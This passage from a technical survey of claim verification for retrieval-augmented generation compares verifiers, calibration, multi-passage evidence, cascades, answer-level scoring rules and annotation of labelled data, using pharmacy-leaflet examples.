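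That conclusion seems too strong. The original MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at a similar size without writing rationales, so the 57.5 may be due more to how that particular model was trained. ThinknCheck also had an advantage over MiniCheck because its training claims came from LLM-AggreFact's own development set. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, Rao and colleagues report 64.7 for ThinknCheck and 50.0 for MiniCheck, which is no better than guessing. But *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.8 for the same MiniCheck model on a filtered sample of SciFact claims. That score is macro-F1, for which guessing also gives about 50, so the choice of metric can't explain a gap of that size, and one of the two evaluations was probably faulty.

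ThinknCheck was most accurate when its rationales were of medium length. When they were very short, it often accepted a claim because the claim reused the document's words. It often rejected claims that the document supported when its rationales were very long. ThinknCheck was also weak at arithmetic, judging 52.2 percent of claims that required a calculation from the document correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding about 400 arithmetic examples and 600 scientific ones to the training data raised this to 61.0 percent.

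### Large models as judges

A large model can check a claim against the retrieved text without special training if its prompt states the rule. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) instructs GPT-6 Astra to use only the supplied evidence. The model must reject a claim if any important part is missing from the evidence, conflicts with it, has a wrong number or date, or goes further than the evidence.

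Adding worked examples to the prompt helps models check claims. Seo and colleagues tested 12 general models and MiniCheck on claims from 14 datasets, which they cleaned to produce ClearFacts. OpenAI's o1 reached a macro-F1 of 85.4 with instructions alone and 88.7 with nine examples, the best result of any model tested. Almost every model improved with examples. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard to write instructions that cover every borderline case. Many earlier comparisons gave large models no examples, which made the performance gap between them and small checkers look smaller than it was.

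The table shows the gap on Hover, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model, with 25,200 synthetic claims that take several steps to check.

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact claims | Hover | CoverBench | All of ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with nine examples | 85.4 | 85.3 | 75.1 | 88.7 |
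| ClearCheck | 81.1 | 81.0 | 66.0 | 83.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 82.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 | 81.2 |

MiniCheck performs close to o1 on the kinds of claims it was designed to check and far worse on others. The extra training closed more than half of the gap on Hover. ClearCheck did equally well with and without written reasoning, which is another reason to doubt that a verifier needs it. The rankings also depend on accurate labels, since MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected or removed faulty labels.

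In 2026 several companies released decision models, which fall between a trained checker and a general judge. A decision model receives the claim, the evidence and a list of permitted answers. It returns one of those answers, along with a probability for each answer on the list, without writing any text. TypeSafe's Jev is one example.

### What a score of 0.9 means

All of these verifiers can produce a number between 0 and 1, but the numbers measure different things.

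| Verifier | What the score is | What 0.9 tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Cosine between two vectors | The texts are similar in topic and wording |
| Entailment model or trained checker | Probability of the class "supported" | The model resolved the case firmly, by the standards of its training data |
| Decision model | Probability of one answer on a fixed list | The same, for the question as the developer worded it |
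| Large model, token probabilities | Probability that the next word is "Yes" | The model was likely to write "Yes" |
| Large model, stated confidence | A number the model writes in its reply | The model wrote "0.9" |
| Large model, repeated votes | Share of runs with the verdict "supported" | Nine runs out of ten agreed |

None of these definitions implies that 90 percent of claims scored 0.9 are supported. Scores with that property are called calibrated, and testing for it requires labelled claims. Do Rosario and Atef tested Jev this way and found that 29 percent of the claims it gave about a 5 percent chance of being supported were supported. Jev was slightly overconfident near the top of the scale.

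Some models limit which scores a developer can use. The interface for GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not provide token probabilities, which leaves only stated confidence or repeated votes. Stated confidence estimates something different from Jev's probabilities and is known to behave poorly on unfamiliar data, which is why Do Rosario and Atef decline to compare the two.

Repeated votes measure consistency, so if a model misreads a sentence the same way in all ten runs, the false claim scores 1.0. Ten votes also allow only eleven possible scores, so a claim threshold of 0.93 has the same effect as one of 1.0. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with ten alternatives generated from the same question and context, then averages the verdicts. With a cut-off of 0.5, it caught only 14 to 17 percent of hallucinated answers. One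 likely reason is that the alternatives contained the same errors.

A claim threshold therefore applies only to one verifier and, as Sinha's move from 0.474 to 0.060 shows, to one kind of material. A team that replaces an entailment model with a prompted judge and keeps its threshold of 0.9 has changed its standard without knowing whether the new one is stricter or looser.

### Evidence spread over several passages

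Suppose one retrieved passage reads "Do not take these tablets with other anti-inflammatory painkillers", and another reads "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller". Together they support the claim "Do not take these tablets with ibuprofen", but neither supports it alone. A verifier that checks each passage separately and keeps the highest score will reject a correct and important warning.

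*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) studied this problem at an earlier stage, in filters that score each retrieved passage against the user's question and drop low-scoring passages before the model writes its answer. One test question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The passage on the film names the actress, Shirley Temple, and the passage on Temple gives the position. The question doesn't mention Temple, so nothing in it points to the passage with the answer.

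Kumar used AUC to measure how well an entailment model separated useful passages from distractors. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen useful passage scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, so 0.5 is chance. On SQuAD, where one passage holds the answer, AUC was 0.927. On three sets of multi-hop questions, which need two or more passages, it was 0.643, 0.560 and 0.523.

The scores themselves were also much lower on HotpotQA, one of the multi-hop sets. Even when the hypothesis included the correct answer, a useful passage received an average entailment probability of only 0.10, compared with 0.69 on SQuAD. The average was 0.54 when both necessary HotpotQA passages were given together, but 0.13 when one of them was paired with a distractor. The higher score therefore came from having all the evidence, not from having more text.

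Even at a threshold of 0.10, the most permissive setting, the filter rejected about 84 percent of the passages containing the answer. In full runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, filtering reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 47.0 to 33.6 percent on HotpotQA, from 34.0 to 27.8 percent on the second set and from 20.9 to 9.7 percent on the third. The loss on HotpotQA was larger with a 3-billion-parameter model, which could have made better use of the deleted passages.

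Breaking the question into steps helped the entailment model find the right passage. Its AUC rose from 0.546 to 0.840 when it received the sub-question for a later step ("What government position did Shirley Temple hold?"). But human annotators wrote those sub-questions. With sub-questions written by a 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.637, and the gain disappeared for questions with more than two steps.

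Kumar's filter scores passages against questions, so the figures do not apply directly to checking claims. A claim names its own subject, which should make the evidence easier to find. But no single passage supports the ibuprofen warning, so scoring each passage separately and taking the best score would fail there for the same reason.

RT4CHART, a system by Yu and colleagues, checks each claim twice. In the local check, a language model compares the claim with overlapping blocks of 25 sentences, where neighbouring blocks share 10 sentences. The local label is "contradicted" if any block contradicts the claim, "supported" if none does and at least one supports it, and "not mentioned" otherwise. In the global check, the model reads the whole context and labels the claim again. If the local check found a supporting or contradicting block, the prompt includes it as a hint about where to look.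 Otherwise the model searches without a hint.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with four sentences about a subscription:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The table uses blocks of two sentences.

| Claim in the answer | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Local label | Final label |
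|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification is not required | contradicted | contradicted | not mentioned | contradicted | contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | not mentioned | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Verified new users can extend the free trial once, by 7 days | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

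The third claim is supported only by sentences 1, 2 and 4 together, and no single block contains all three. Only the global check distinguishes this claim from the invented one about email support.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth. An answer counts as hallucinated if any of its claims fails. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the system flagged, and F1 combines the two.

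| Test set | Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | Vectara's detector | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| | GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| | RT4CHART, local check only | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| | RT4CHART, both checks | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | Vectara's detector | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| | RT4CHART, local check only | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
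| | RT4CHART, both checks | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |

The RT4CHART paper presents the rise in F1 from 0.424 to 0.776 as an 83 percent improvement over the best existing detector. Most of that gain comes from the choice of model. RT4CHART runs on GPT-4o mini, which reached 0.727 with a single prompt, so the two-stage design added about 0.05. On the larger test set, the global check caught more hallucinated answers but raised enough false alarms to leave F1 unchanged. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised F1 to 0.887 on the first set and lowered it to 0.795 on the second. Both changes were larger than those from adding the global check.

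The design has a clearer advantage in locating errors. On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART scored 0.404 for overlap between the text it flagged and the text annotators had marked, while the single prompt scored 0.081. F1 rose from 0.74–0.78 with blocks of 15 sentences to 0.83–0.84 with blocks of 25 or 35. The shorter blocks mainly lowered precision, perhaps because a short block can seem to contradict a claim that the next paragraph would explain.

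### Current standing on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth

The most recent comparison is in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, a system that asks commercial models from different providers about each part of a claim and combines the answers with fixed rules. The table gives the system's balanced accuracy next to the six highest averages on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

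| Verifier | Average of 11 datasets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 89.2 |
| nimble-v4 | 77.8 | 88.9 |

Hobbs and Hinson fixed the system before the test, ran every test claim once and published the predictions, which is more care than most vendors take. They describe the result as level with the best published system. Their results support that description, since GauntletScore's 95 percent interval, 78.5 to 80.5, includes the next five averages in the table. The comparison leaves out a version of ThinknCheck with extra scientific and arithmetic training. Rao and colleagues report a score of 79.2 for that version, which has only 1 billion parameters.

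Combining three models was also not clearly better than using one. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the complete system scored 80.0 and the general-purpose frontier model inside it scored 79.6 alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the lead reported in the paper comes from AggreFact-CNN, where each claim is a summary several sentences long and the source is a full news article. GauntletScore reached 76.5 there, against 70.1 for the next best on the leaderboard. But that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so the interval runs from 69.8 to 83.0, and the frontier model alone scored 75.0 on a sample. A RAG system that splits its answers into claims first would also seldom send a verifier a whole summary.

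Every verifier in the study scored lower on long documents. One of the two decision models inside GauntletScore scored 80.2 on sources under 200 words and 74.7 on sources of 800 words or more. GauntletScore itself fell from 81.0 to 77.4. The mix of datasets differs between those lengths, so length may not account for all of the drop.

Scores also depend on which claims are sampled. Jev has 78.7 on the leaderboard, but Do Rosario and Atef measured 73.3 on 495 claims from the development set, so a one-point gap between verifiers in different papers means very little. Progress on this benchmark has also been slow, with the leaders only about two points above the older 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Label errors probably account for some of the remaining gap to 100.

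Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors a verifier makes. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore accepted 84.9 percent of supported claims and rejected 90.8 percent of unsupported ones. One of its decision models, used alone, accepted 92.7 percent and rejected 78.9 percent, yet the two differ by only two points in balanced accuracy. Without checking, 7.8 percent of the claims are unsupported. The published rates imply that about 1.9 percent of accepted claims are unsupported after checking with the decision model, and 0.9 percent with GauntletScore. But GauntletScore rejects about 2,280 supported claims, compared with 1,100 for the decision model, and roughly two out of three GauntletScore rejections are false alarms.

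### Passing hard claims to a stronger verifier

Running a strong verifier on every claim takes a lot of compute. In a cascade, a lightweight verifier checks each claim first, and the system sends the claim to a stronger verifier only if the first one's confidence is below a chosen threshold. This confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the lightweight verifier's probability that the claim is supported.

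Do Rosario and Atef simulated this with Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Their company sells claim verification and is a customer of both providers. The costs are list prices for 1,000 claims.

| Set-up | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3 | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, about 30% of claims passed on | 74.1 | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8 | 14.1% | $8.93 |

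With 495 claims, the differences in balanced accuracy are too small to be meaningful, but the difference in misses between the two models used alone is real. Someone who chose the cheaper model after comparing only the first column would save 99 percent of the cost but let through many more unsupported claims. The cascade falls between the two models on both misses and cost.

Do Rosario and Atef then passed on about the same share of claims to the stronger model, but chose them at random instead of by Jev's confidence. Balanced accuracy was 73.4 and the cost was $2.81, which they could not distinguish statistically from the confidence-based version. The saving came from using the expensive model less often, and the data do not show that confidence picked the right claims. Jev's probabilities separate supported from unsupported claims well (AUC 0.868), but they are worse at separating its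 correct verdicts from its mistakes (0.722), which is what a cascade depends on. When a verifier gives a wrong verdict with high confidence, the claim never reaches the stronger model.

The best confidence cut-off also changed depending on which claims were used to choose it, mostly alternating between one that passed on 17 percent of claims and one that passed on 65 percent. The stricter setting reduced accepted unsupported claims to 13.6 percent at a cost of $6.43, about matching GPT-6 Astra for less money, but this was measured on the same claims used to compare the settings.

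Cheap verifiers seem dependable when they are most confident. When Jev judged only the 35 percent of claims it was most confident about, 97.1 percent of those it accepted were supported. GauntletScore's first stage similarly accepts a claim without consulting the frontier model if both decision models find it supported with high confidence. This settled 20 percent of the test claims, and 98.7 percent of those verdicts were correct. The other 80 percent still needed the frontier model, so the saving was modest.

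Another way to cut costs is to combine many cheap verifiers. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a September 2026 system that feeds the verdicts of ten small open models into a statistical model trained to weigh them. Its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower than a frontier judge's, and it cost roughly one sixty-fourth as much.

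## Combining claim verdicts into a score for the answer

Verification gives each claim i in an answer a verifier score, sᵢ, and a verdict, vᵢ, which is 1 if the system accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it. The system then needs a rule to combine these into one score or decision for the whole answer.

### Four combination rules

- Supported share: F = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n
- Lowest claim score: L = min(s₁, …, sₙ)
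- Every claim supported: A = v₁ × … × vₙ
- Harm-weighted share: W = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In the last formula, wᵢ weights claim i by the harm an error in it could cause. A equals 1 exactly when L reaches the claim threshold, so the two rules make the same decision. L keeps more information, so a developer can use it to rank answers or try a new threshold without running the verifier again.

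Suppose the pharmacy's help page gives an answer about a painkiller that contains five claims. In one version the pack size is wrong, and in the other the daily limit is given as eight tablets instead of six. The scores and weights in the table are made up, and the claim threshold is 0.7.

| Claim | Harm weight | Scores if the pack size is wrong | Scores if the daily limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
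| One or two tablets at a time | 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| With food | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Daily limit | 6 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Not for people with stomach ulcers | 6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pack size | 1 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| **Supported share, F** | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Lowest score, L** | | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Every claim supported, A** | | 0 | 0 |
| **Harm-weighted share, W** | | 0.95 | 0.70 |

F is the same for both versions, and A rejects both. L ranks the dangerous version higher, because a verifier score measures how well the text supports a claim, not the consequences of an error. Only W ranks the dangerous version lower, and a cut-off of 0.9 on W would withhold only that version.

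W is still an average, though, so extra correct claims can hide a dangerous error. If the second version gained 20 correct claims with a weight of 2 each, W would rise to 54/60, or 0.90, and the system would show the wrong daily limit. The sum of the rejected claims' weights, with no division, avoids this problem. It is 1 for the wrong pack size and 6 for the wrong limit, however many correct claims the answer contains.

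*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the claim scores, (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n). A weak claim lowers this mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole answer. The geometric means in the example are 0.60 and 0.76, while the ordinary averages are 0.78 and 0.82. This rule also becomes less sensitive to a weak claim as the answer gets longer. One claim at 0.10 among nineteen at 0.95 still leaves a geometric mean of 0.85.

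Bouchard and colleagues compared several of these rules. The lowest claim score correlated less strongly with an answer's overall factuality than the average score did, by 0.10 to 0.17. This comparison favours averaging, because they measured overall factuality as an average of claim labels. They note that the lowest score may still suit high-risk uses, where catching any unsupported claim matters more.

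A strict rule can also show why an answer failed. Yu and colleagues label an answer "contradicted" if any claim is contradicted, "not mentioned" if none is contradicted but at least one is missing from the context, and "supported" otherwise.

### Where the weights come from

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether the claim was correct. To test the labels, they took model answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o falsify the most important piece of information in each answer. On questions with a single answer, such as how many planets there are, the share of all claims that were supported fell only from 82.6 to 76.6 percent. The share of vital claims that were supported fell from 72.8 to 48.7 percent, and the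 proportion of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim rose from 45.0 to 89.5 percent.

That last measure is the most sensitive, but it also failed 45 percent of the unaltered answers. A system that withheld every answer with an unsupported vital claim would therefore withhold many answers.

The study leaves the numerical weights open. *MAD-Fact* (2025) sets them by having several models answer the same question and counting how many answers mention each claim. Frequency seems a poor guide to harm, since a rare but serious drug interaction might appear in only one answer. Importance to the question also differs from harm, since the number of tablets in a pack is harmless information even when it is exactly what the user asked for.

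A developer can avoid choosing weights by reporting dangerous errors separately. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak et al., 2026) reports the supported share alongside a safety error rate, which is the percentage of drug-disease and drug-side-effect claims that the checker labels "contradicted". When the paper's small trained checkers used only the retrieved text, Med42-Llama3-8B had a higher supported share than Med-Qwen2-7B (67.3 vs. 62.3 percent) but also a higher safety error rate (28.9 vs. 19.6 percent). With GPT-4.1 as the checker, the safety error rates were almost equal, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. The safety error rate excludes invented claims that the retrieved text doesn't mention.

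LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Faithfulness (Critical Information)*, a commercial test, still scores answers by the share of claims that are supported, but its questions cover only facts where an error carries serious risk, such as a refund deadline. This works for comparing systems before release, but it doesn't help with scoring a live answer that mixes trivial and high-risk claims. Legal answers also need their own harm weights.

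### The effect of length

If each claim in an answer is supported with probability p, independently of the others, the expected share of supported claims is p regardless of the number of claims. The probability that all n claims are supported is pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. The table uses p = 0.98.

| Claims in the answer | Expected supported share | Probability that every claim is supported |
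|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% |

For 95 percent of 20-claim answers to be fully supported, p would have to be about 0.9974, or roughly one unsupported claim in 390.

False alarms build up in the same way. GauntletScore accepted 84.9 percent of supported claims on RAGTruth. If errors were independent, it would accept every claim in a fully faithful ten-claim answer only 19 percent of the time. For the decision model that accepted 92.7 percent of supported claims, the figure would be 47 percent. A strict answer rule therefore needs a verifier with very few false alarms, or it will withhold most good answers. How strict the rule should be depends on the risk tier.

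*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on financial requests, sorted responses from the model Kimi K3 into four groups by number of claims. The share of responses with at least one hallucinated or unverified claim rose from 43 percent in the group with the fewest claims to 81 percent in the group with the most, while the share of all claims that were hallucinated or unverified stayed between 3.6 and 4.6 percent. Longer responses may also answer harder questions, but the nearly constant rate per claim suggests that most of the increase comes from having more claims.

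### When errors cluster

The formula pⁿ assumes that every answer has the same error rate. In practice, a failed search can leave a model without evidence for half of its answer, while other answers have no errors at all. Suppose 90 percent of answers have an error rate of 0.5 percent per claim and the other 10 percent have a rate of 15.5 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but the probability that a 20-claim answer is fully supported becomes:

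0.9 × 0.995²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.845²⁰ ≈ 0.82

This proportion of fully supported answers is well above the 0.67 expected if errors were independent. For a given average error rate, variation between answers always raises the proportion that are fully supported. The remaining answers contain more unsupported claims, and those in the bad group average about three each. A developer therefore can't work out how many answers will fail from the claim-level error rate alone, and has to count failed answers directly.

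The errors in *AgenticFinBench* were concentrated in a small share of the questions. Across its 18 configurations, the worst 10 percent of questions accounted for 38 to 93 percent of the hallucinated or unverified claims. At 93 percent, a reviewer who could identify those questions would find almost every error.

Errors might also cluster because one mistake leads to the next. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hallucination rates often rose towards the end of a text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found little sign that one error leads to another. It marked each fact in a response as 0 if supported and 1 if not, and found correlations close to zero between facts up to eight positions apart. Errors in the first sentence also did not spread through the rest of the response.

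This result is compatible with the concentration in *AgenticFinBench*. The calculation subtracts each response's average error rate, which removes differences between good and bad responses. It shows that errors are scattered within a response, even if some responses have many more errors than others.

### What a high supported share can hide

The supported share measures only precision, so a system can raise it by saying little. An answer whose only claim is "take the tablets with food" scores 1.00 if the leaflet contains that instruction.

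Repeating a supported claim can also raise the score. The leaflet answer from the start had three supported claims out of four, for a score of 0.75. If it restated the food advice six more times in different words and the splitter kept every version, it would score 0.9 and pass a 90 percent threshold with the invented interval still in it. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score above 80 percent while providing almost no substantial knowledge. Such a text about a footballer might say that he is a professional player, is part of a squad and plays in a league.

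Their remedy is to choose which claims to count. CORE never keeps two claims if one follows from the other. Among the sets of claims that remain possible, it picks the one with the greatest total informativeness, where the informativeness of claim c is:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject of that kind, such as "this person exists". A claim that is certain given H has a weight of zero. In the leaflet example, CORE would reduce the seven versions of the food advice to one and bring the score back to 0.75.

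Removing repeats does not correct for omissions. For example, an answer might give the limit of six tablets a day but leave out the leaflet's warning that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor first. Wanner and colleagues tested this kind of error by deleting the key information from answers. On single-answer questions, the share of supported claims barely changed, from 82.6 to 82.8 percent.

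### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, compare three texts: the model's response, the retrieved context and a reference answer that is known to be correct and complete. Precision is the share of response claims that the reference answer supports, and recall is the share of reference claims that the response includes. Their F1 score combines the two. A further measure, context utilization, isolates omissions that are the model's fault:

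U = (reference claims found in both the context and the response) / (reference claims found in the context)

If the search finds four of the facts in the reference answer and the response includes two of them, U is 0.5. A fact that the search missed doesn't count against the model.

Ru and colleagues ran eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains. Faithfulness ranged from 87.9 to 95.9 percent, but F1 was much lower, from 42.1 to 52.7. The system that paired GPT-4 with a keyword search was the least faithful, at 87.9 percent, but had the second-highest F1, at 50.3. With the same search, Mixtral was more faithful (92.0 percent) but had an F1 of only 42.9. Context utilization was between 55 and 61 percent, so these older models left out about four in ten of the relevant facts they were given.

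The F1 scores are low partly because of the reference answers. For GPT-4 with keyword search, 39 percent of claims counted as incorrect, yet the retrieved text supported most of these. Some were probably true details missing from the reference answer.

RAGChecker's scores agreed fairly well with people's preferences between pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.62 for overall quality, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators and 0.48 for the best existing metric. But RAGChecker needs a reference answer for every question, so developers can use it on a test set but not on live traffic.

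Q-CARE, which Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, works without reference answers. A language model divides the question into sub-questions and the answer into claims. It then computes three scores:

- Completeness = sub-questions fully answered / all sub-questions
- Conciseness = claims that help answer those sub-questions / all claims
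- Verifiableness = claims supported by a retrieved passage / all claims

Verifiableness is the supported share, checked one passage at a time, which is a weakness when the evidence is spread over several passages.

Choi and colleagues measured agreement with human judges on eight models' answers to 320 questions. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Closed questions have a definite answer, and open questions have several valid ones.

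| Metric | Question type | Completeness | Conciseness | Verifiableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-CARE | Closed | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| RAGChecker | Closed | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| *Ragas* | Closed | 0.44 | – | 0.31 |
| Q-CARE | Open | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| RAGChecker | Open | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| *Ragas* | Open | 0.28 | – | 0.14 |

Q-CARE did best throughout, but the human judges labelled sub-questions and claims within Q-CARE's own procedure, which gives it an advantage. In a fairer test on MTRAG, a separate benchmark of conversations, Q-CARE with the better of two underlying models beat six existing metrics on three of four datasets for both faithfulness and completeness. Correlations around 0.5 are useful for comparing systems over many questions but too low for deciding whether a single answer is complete.

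Neither method is sure to detect the missing kidney warning. "How many tablets can I take in a day?" is a single question, and "six" answers it, so Q-CARE may give full marks for completeness. RAGChecker would detect the omission only if the reference answer included the warning.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, start from the retrieved documents instead. They extract the facts, have a language model rate each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for centrality to the topic, and combine the ratings into an importance weight. Their weighted recall is:

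R = (total importance of the facts the answer includes) / (total importance of all the selected facts)

The kidney warning would be one of those facts if the model rated it important enough to select. A developer could add potential harm as a criterion for the ratings.

Recall has the opposite weakness from precision, since a model can raise it by writing more. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims per reference fact and had the highest recall of six models, at 44.4 percent, but the lowest precision, at 28.6 percent. GPT-4o mini wrote 5.2 claims per fact and had almost the same recall, at 42.6 percent, but a precision of 38.6 percent. Developers therefore need to read the two scores together.

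### Estimating truth through faithfulness

All of these rules can also take a different kind of claim score. FRANQ, described by Fadeeva (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation*, estimates whether a claim is true. It first estimates the probability that the claim is faithful to the retrieved context, then estimates its truth separately for the faithful and unfaithful cases:

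P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) × P(true | unfaithful)

The separation is useful because a claim's reliability depends on the document if the claim is faithful, and on the model's training if it isn't. In experiments with several datasets, tasks and models, FRANQ detected factual errors in RAG answers more accurately than existing methods.

If the claim about the invented four-hour interval between doses has, using made-up probabilities, a 0.10 chance of being faithful, a 0.95 chance of being true if faithful and a 0.70 chance of being true if unfaithful, then P(true) = 0.095 + 0.63, or about 0.73. At a claim threshold of 0.7, the system would accept an interval that the leaflet never mentions. That may be reasonable for casual questions, where a correct answer from memory is still helpful, but P(true) is the wrong score for a service that promises answers users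 can check against the leaflet.

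## Building the labelled data

To choose or test a claim threshold, a developer needs claims that people have already labelled with the correct verdict. The best source is the developer's own system, because natural errors are harder to catch than invented ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request. The same method reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, their own set of RAG answers, where the errors arose in ordinary use.

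### What one record holds

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How should I take these tablets? |
| Retrieved context | Every leaflet passage the model received, in full |
| Answer | The whole answer, as the user would see it |
| Claim | Doses should be at least four hours apart |
| Label | Not mentioned |
| Evidence span | None (for other labels, the sentence that decides the matter) |
| Severity | High: too short an interval could cause an overdose |
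| Annotator | A07, first vote |

The retrieved context has to be complete. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions about 24 research papers. The scoring script cut each cited passage to its first 1,500 characters, which affected 128 of the 132 cited RAG claims and none of the wiki's 241. The scorer found support for 19 percent of the RAG claims and 40 percent of the wiki's. With full passages, it found support for 54 percent of the RAG claims and 42 percent of the wiki's. The mistake was discovered because two people labelled 100 of the claims using the full passages.

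Before looking for support, annotators should rate each claim's severity by the harm that would follow if it were wrong. Otherwise an unsupported claim may seem more serious than it is. The record should keep every annotator's vote and the final label, since the votes show which annotators are unreliable. It should also store the verifier score and the claim's chance of selection, but annotators shouldn't see the score.

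### A guideline for hard cases

Most disagreements concern a few recurring kinds of claim, and a written rule for each prevents a lot of argument. The examples below are invented.

| Case | Retrieved context | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | At most two tablets at a time and six in 24 hours | Three full doses reach the daily limit | Supported |
| Harmless rounding | The trial enrolled 2,987 people | About 3,000 people took part | Supported |
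| Harmful rounding | No more than 7.5 mg a day | You can take up to 8 mg a day | Contradicted |
| Hedge removed | May cause drowsiness | These tablets cause drowsiness | Not mentioned |
| Warning softened | Do not drink alcohol | It may be best to limit alcohol | Contradicted |
| General vocabulary | Contains an analgesic | Contains a painkiller | Supported |
| Outdated source | Up to eight tablets a day | Up to eight tablets a day | Supported |

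The rules for calculation, vocabulary and wrong sources follow the guideline that Chen and colleagues gave their annotators. Annotators may accept paraphrase, arithmetic and reasoning from the passage. They may look up general terms, but they may use facts about specific people, dates or events only if the passage supplies them. In one example, an answer describes Pete Docter as the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The article mentions only "Docter", so the label is "not mentioned", although the job title is correct.

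Annotators also need a rule for relative dates. If a page dated 1 August 2024 gives a share price for "today" and an answer gives the same price for 8 August, annotators label the claim "contradicted" under the guideline. When passages conflict, annotators weigh their dates and authority, so they would label the claim about eight tablets "contradicted" if the search had also returned the current leaflet.

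The guideline has no rule for rounding or hedging. A workable one is to ask whether someone acting on the claim might do something the passage rules out, or be surer than the passage justifies. If two labels fit equally well, annotators following the guideline choose "contradicted" over the others and "not mentioned" over "supported". This is cautious, but it makes a verifier look more lenient than a looser rule would.

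### Choosing which claims to label

Each use that will have its own threshold needs its own sample of real traffic, because error rates vary widely. In TRIVIA+, 14 percent of answers to questions about COVID were unfaithful, compared with 50 percent for questions that required reasoning over a paragraph.

A random sample from a good system consists mostly of easy, supported claims, so it is more efficient to oversample claims with low verifier scores and rare claims that could do serious harm, such as claims about doses or deadlines. Chen and colleagues selected questions where one model's answer shared few words with the correct answer. In the resulting set, 35 percent of answers were unfaithful, which is not an estimate of the rate in normal use.

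To recover the true rate, the developer gives each label a weight equal to one divided by its claim's chance of selection:

estimated error rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if claim i is unsupported and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system produces 100,000 claims in a month and annotators label 900 of them.

| Verifier score | Claims in traffic | Claims labelled | Unsupported | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
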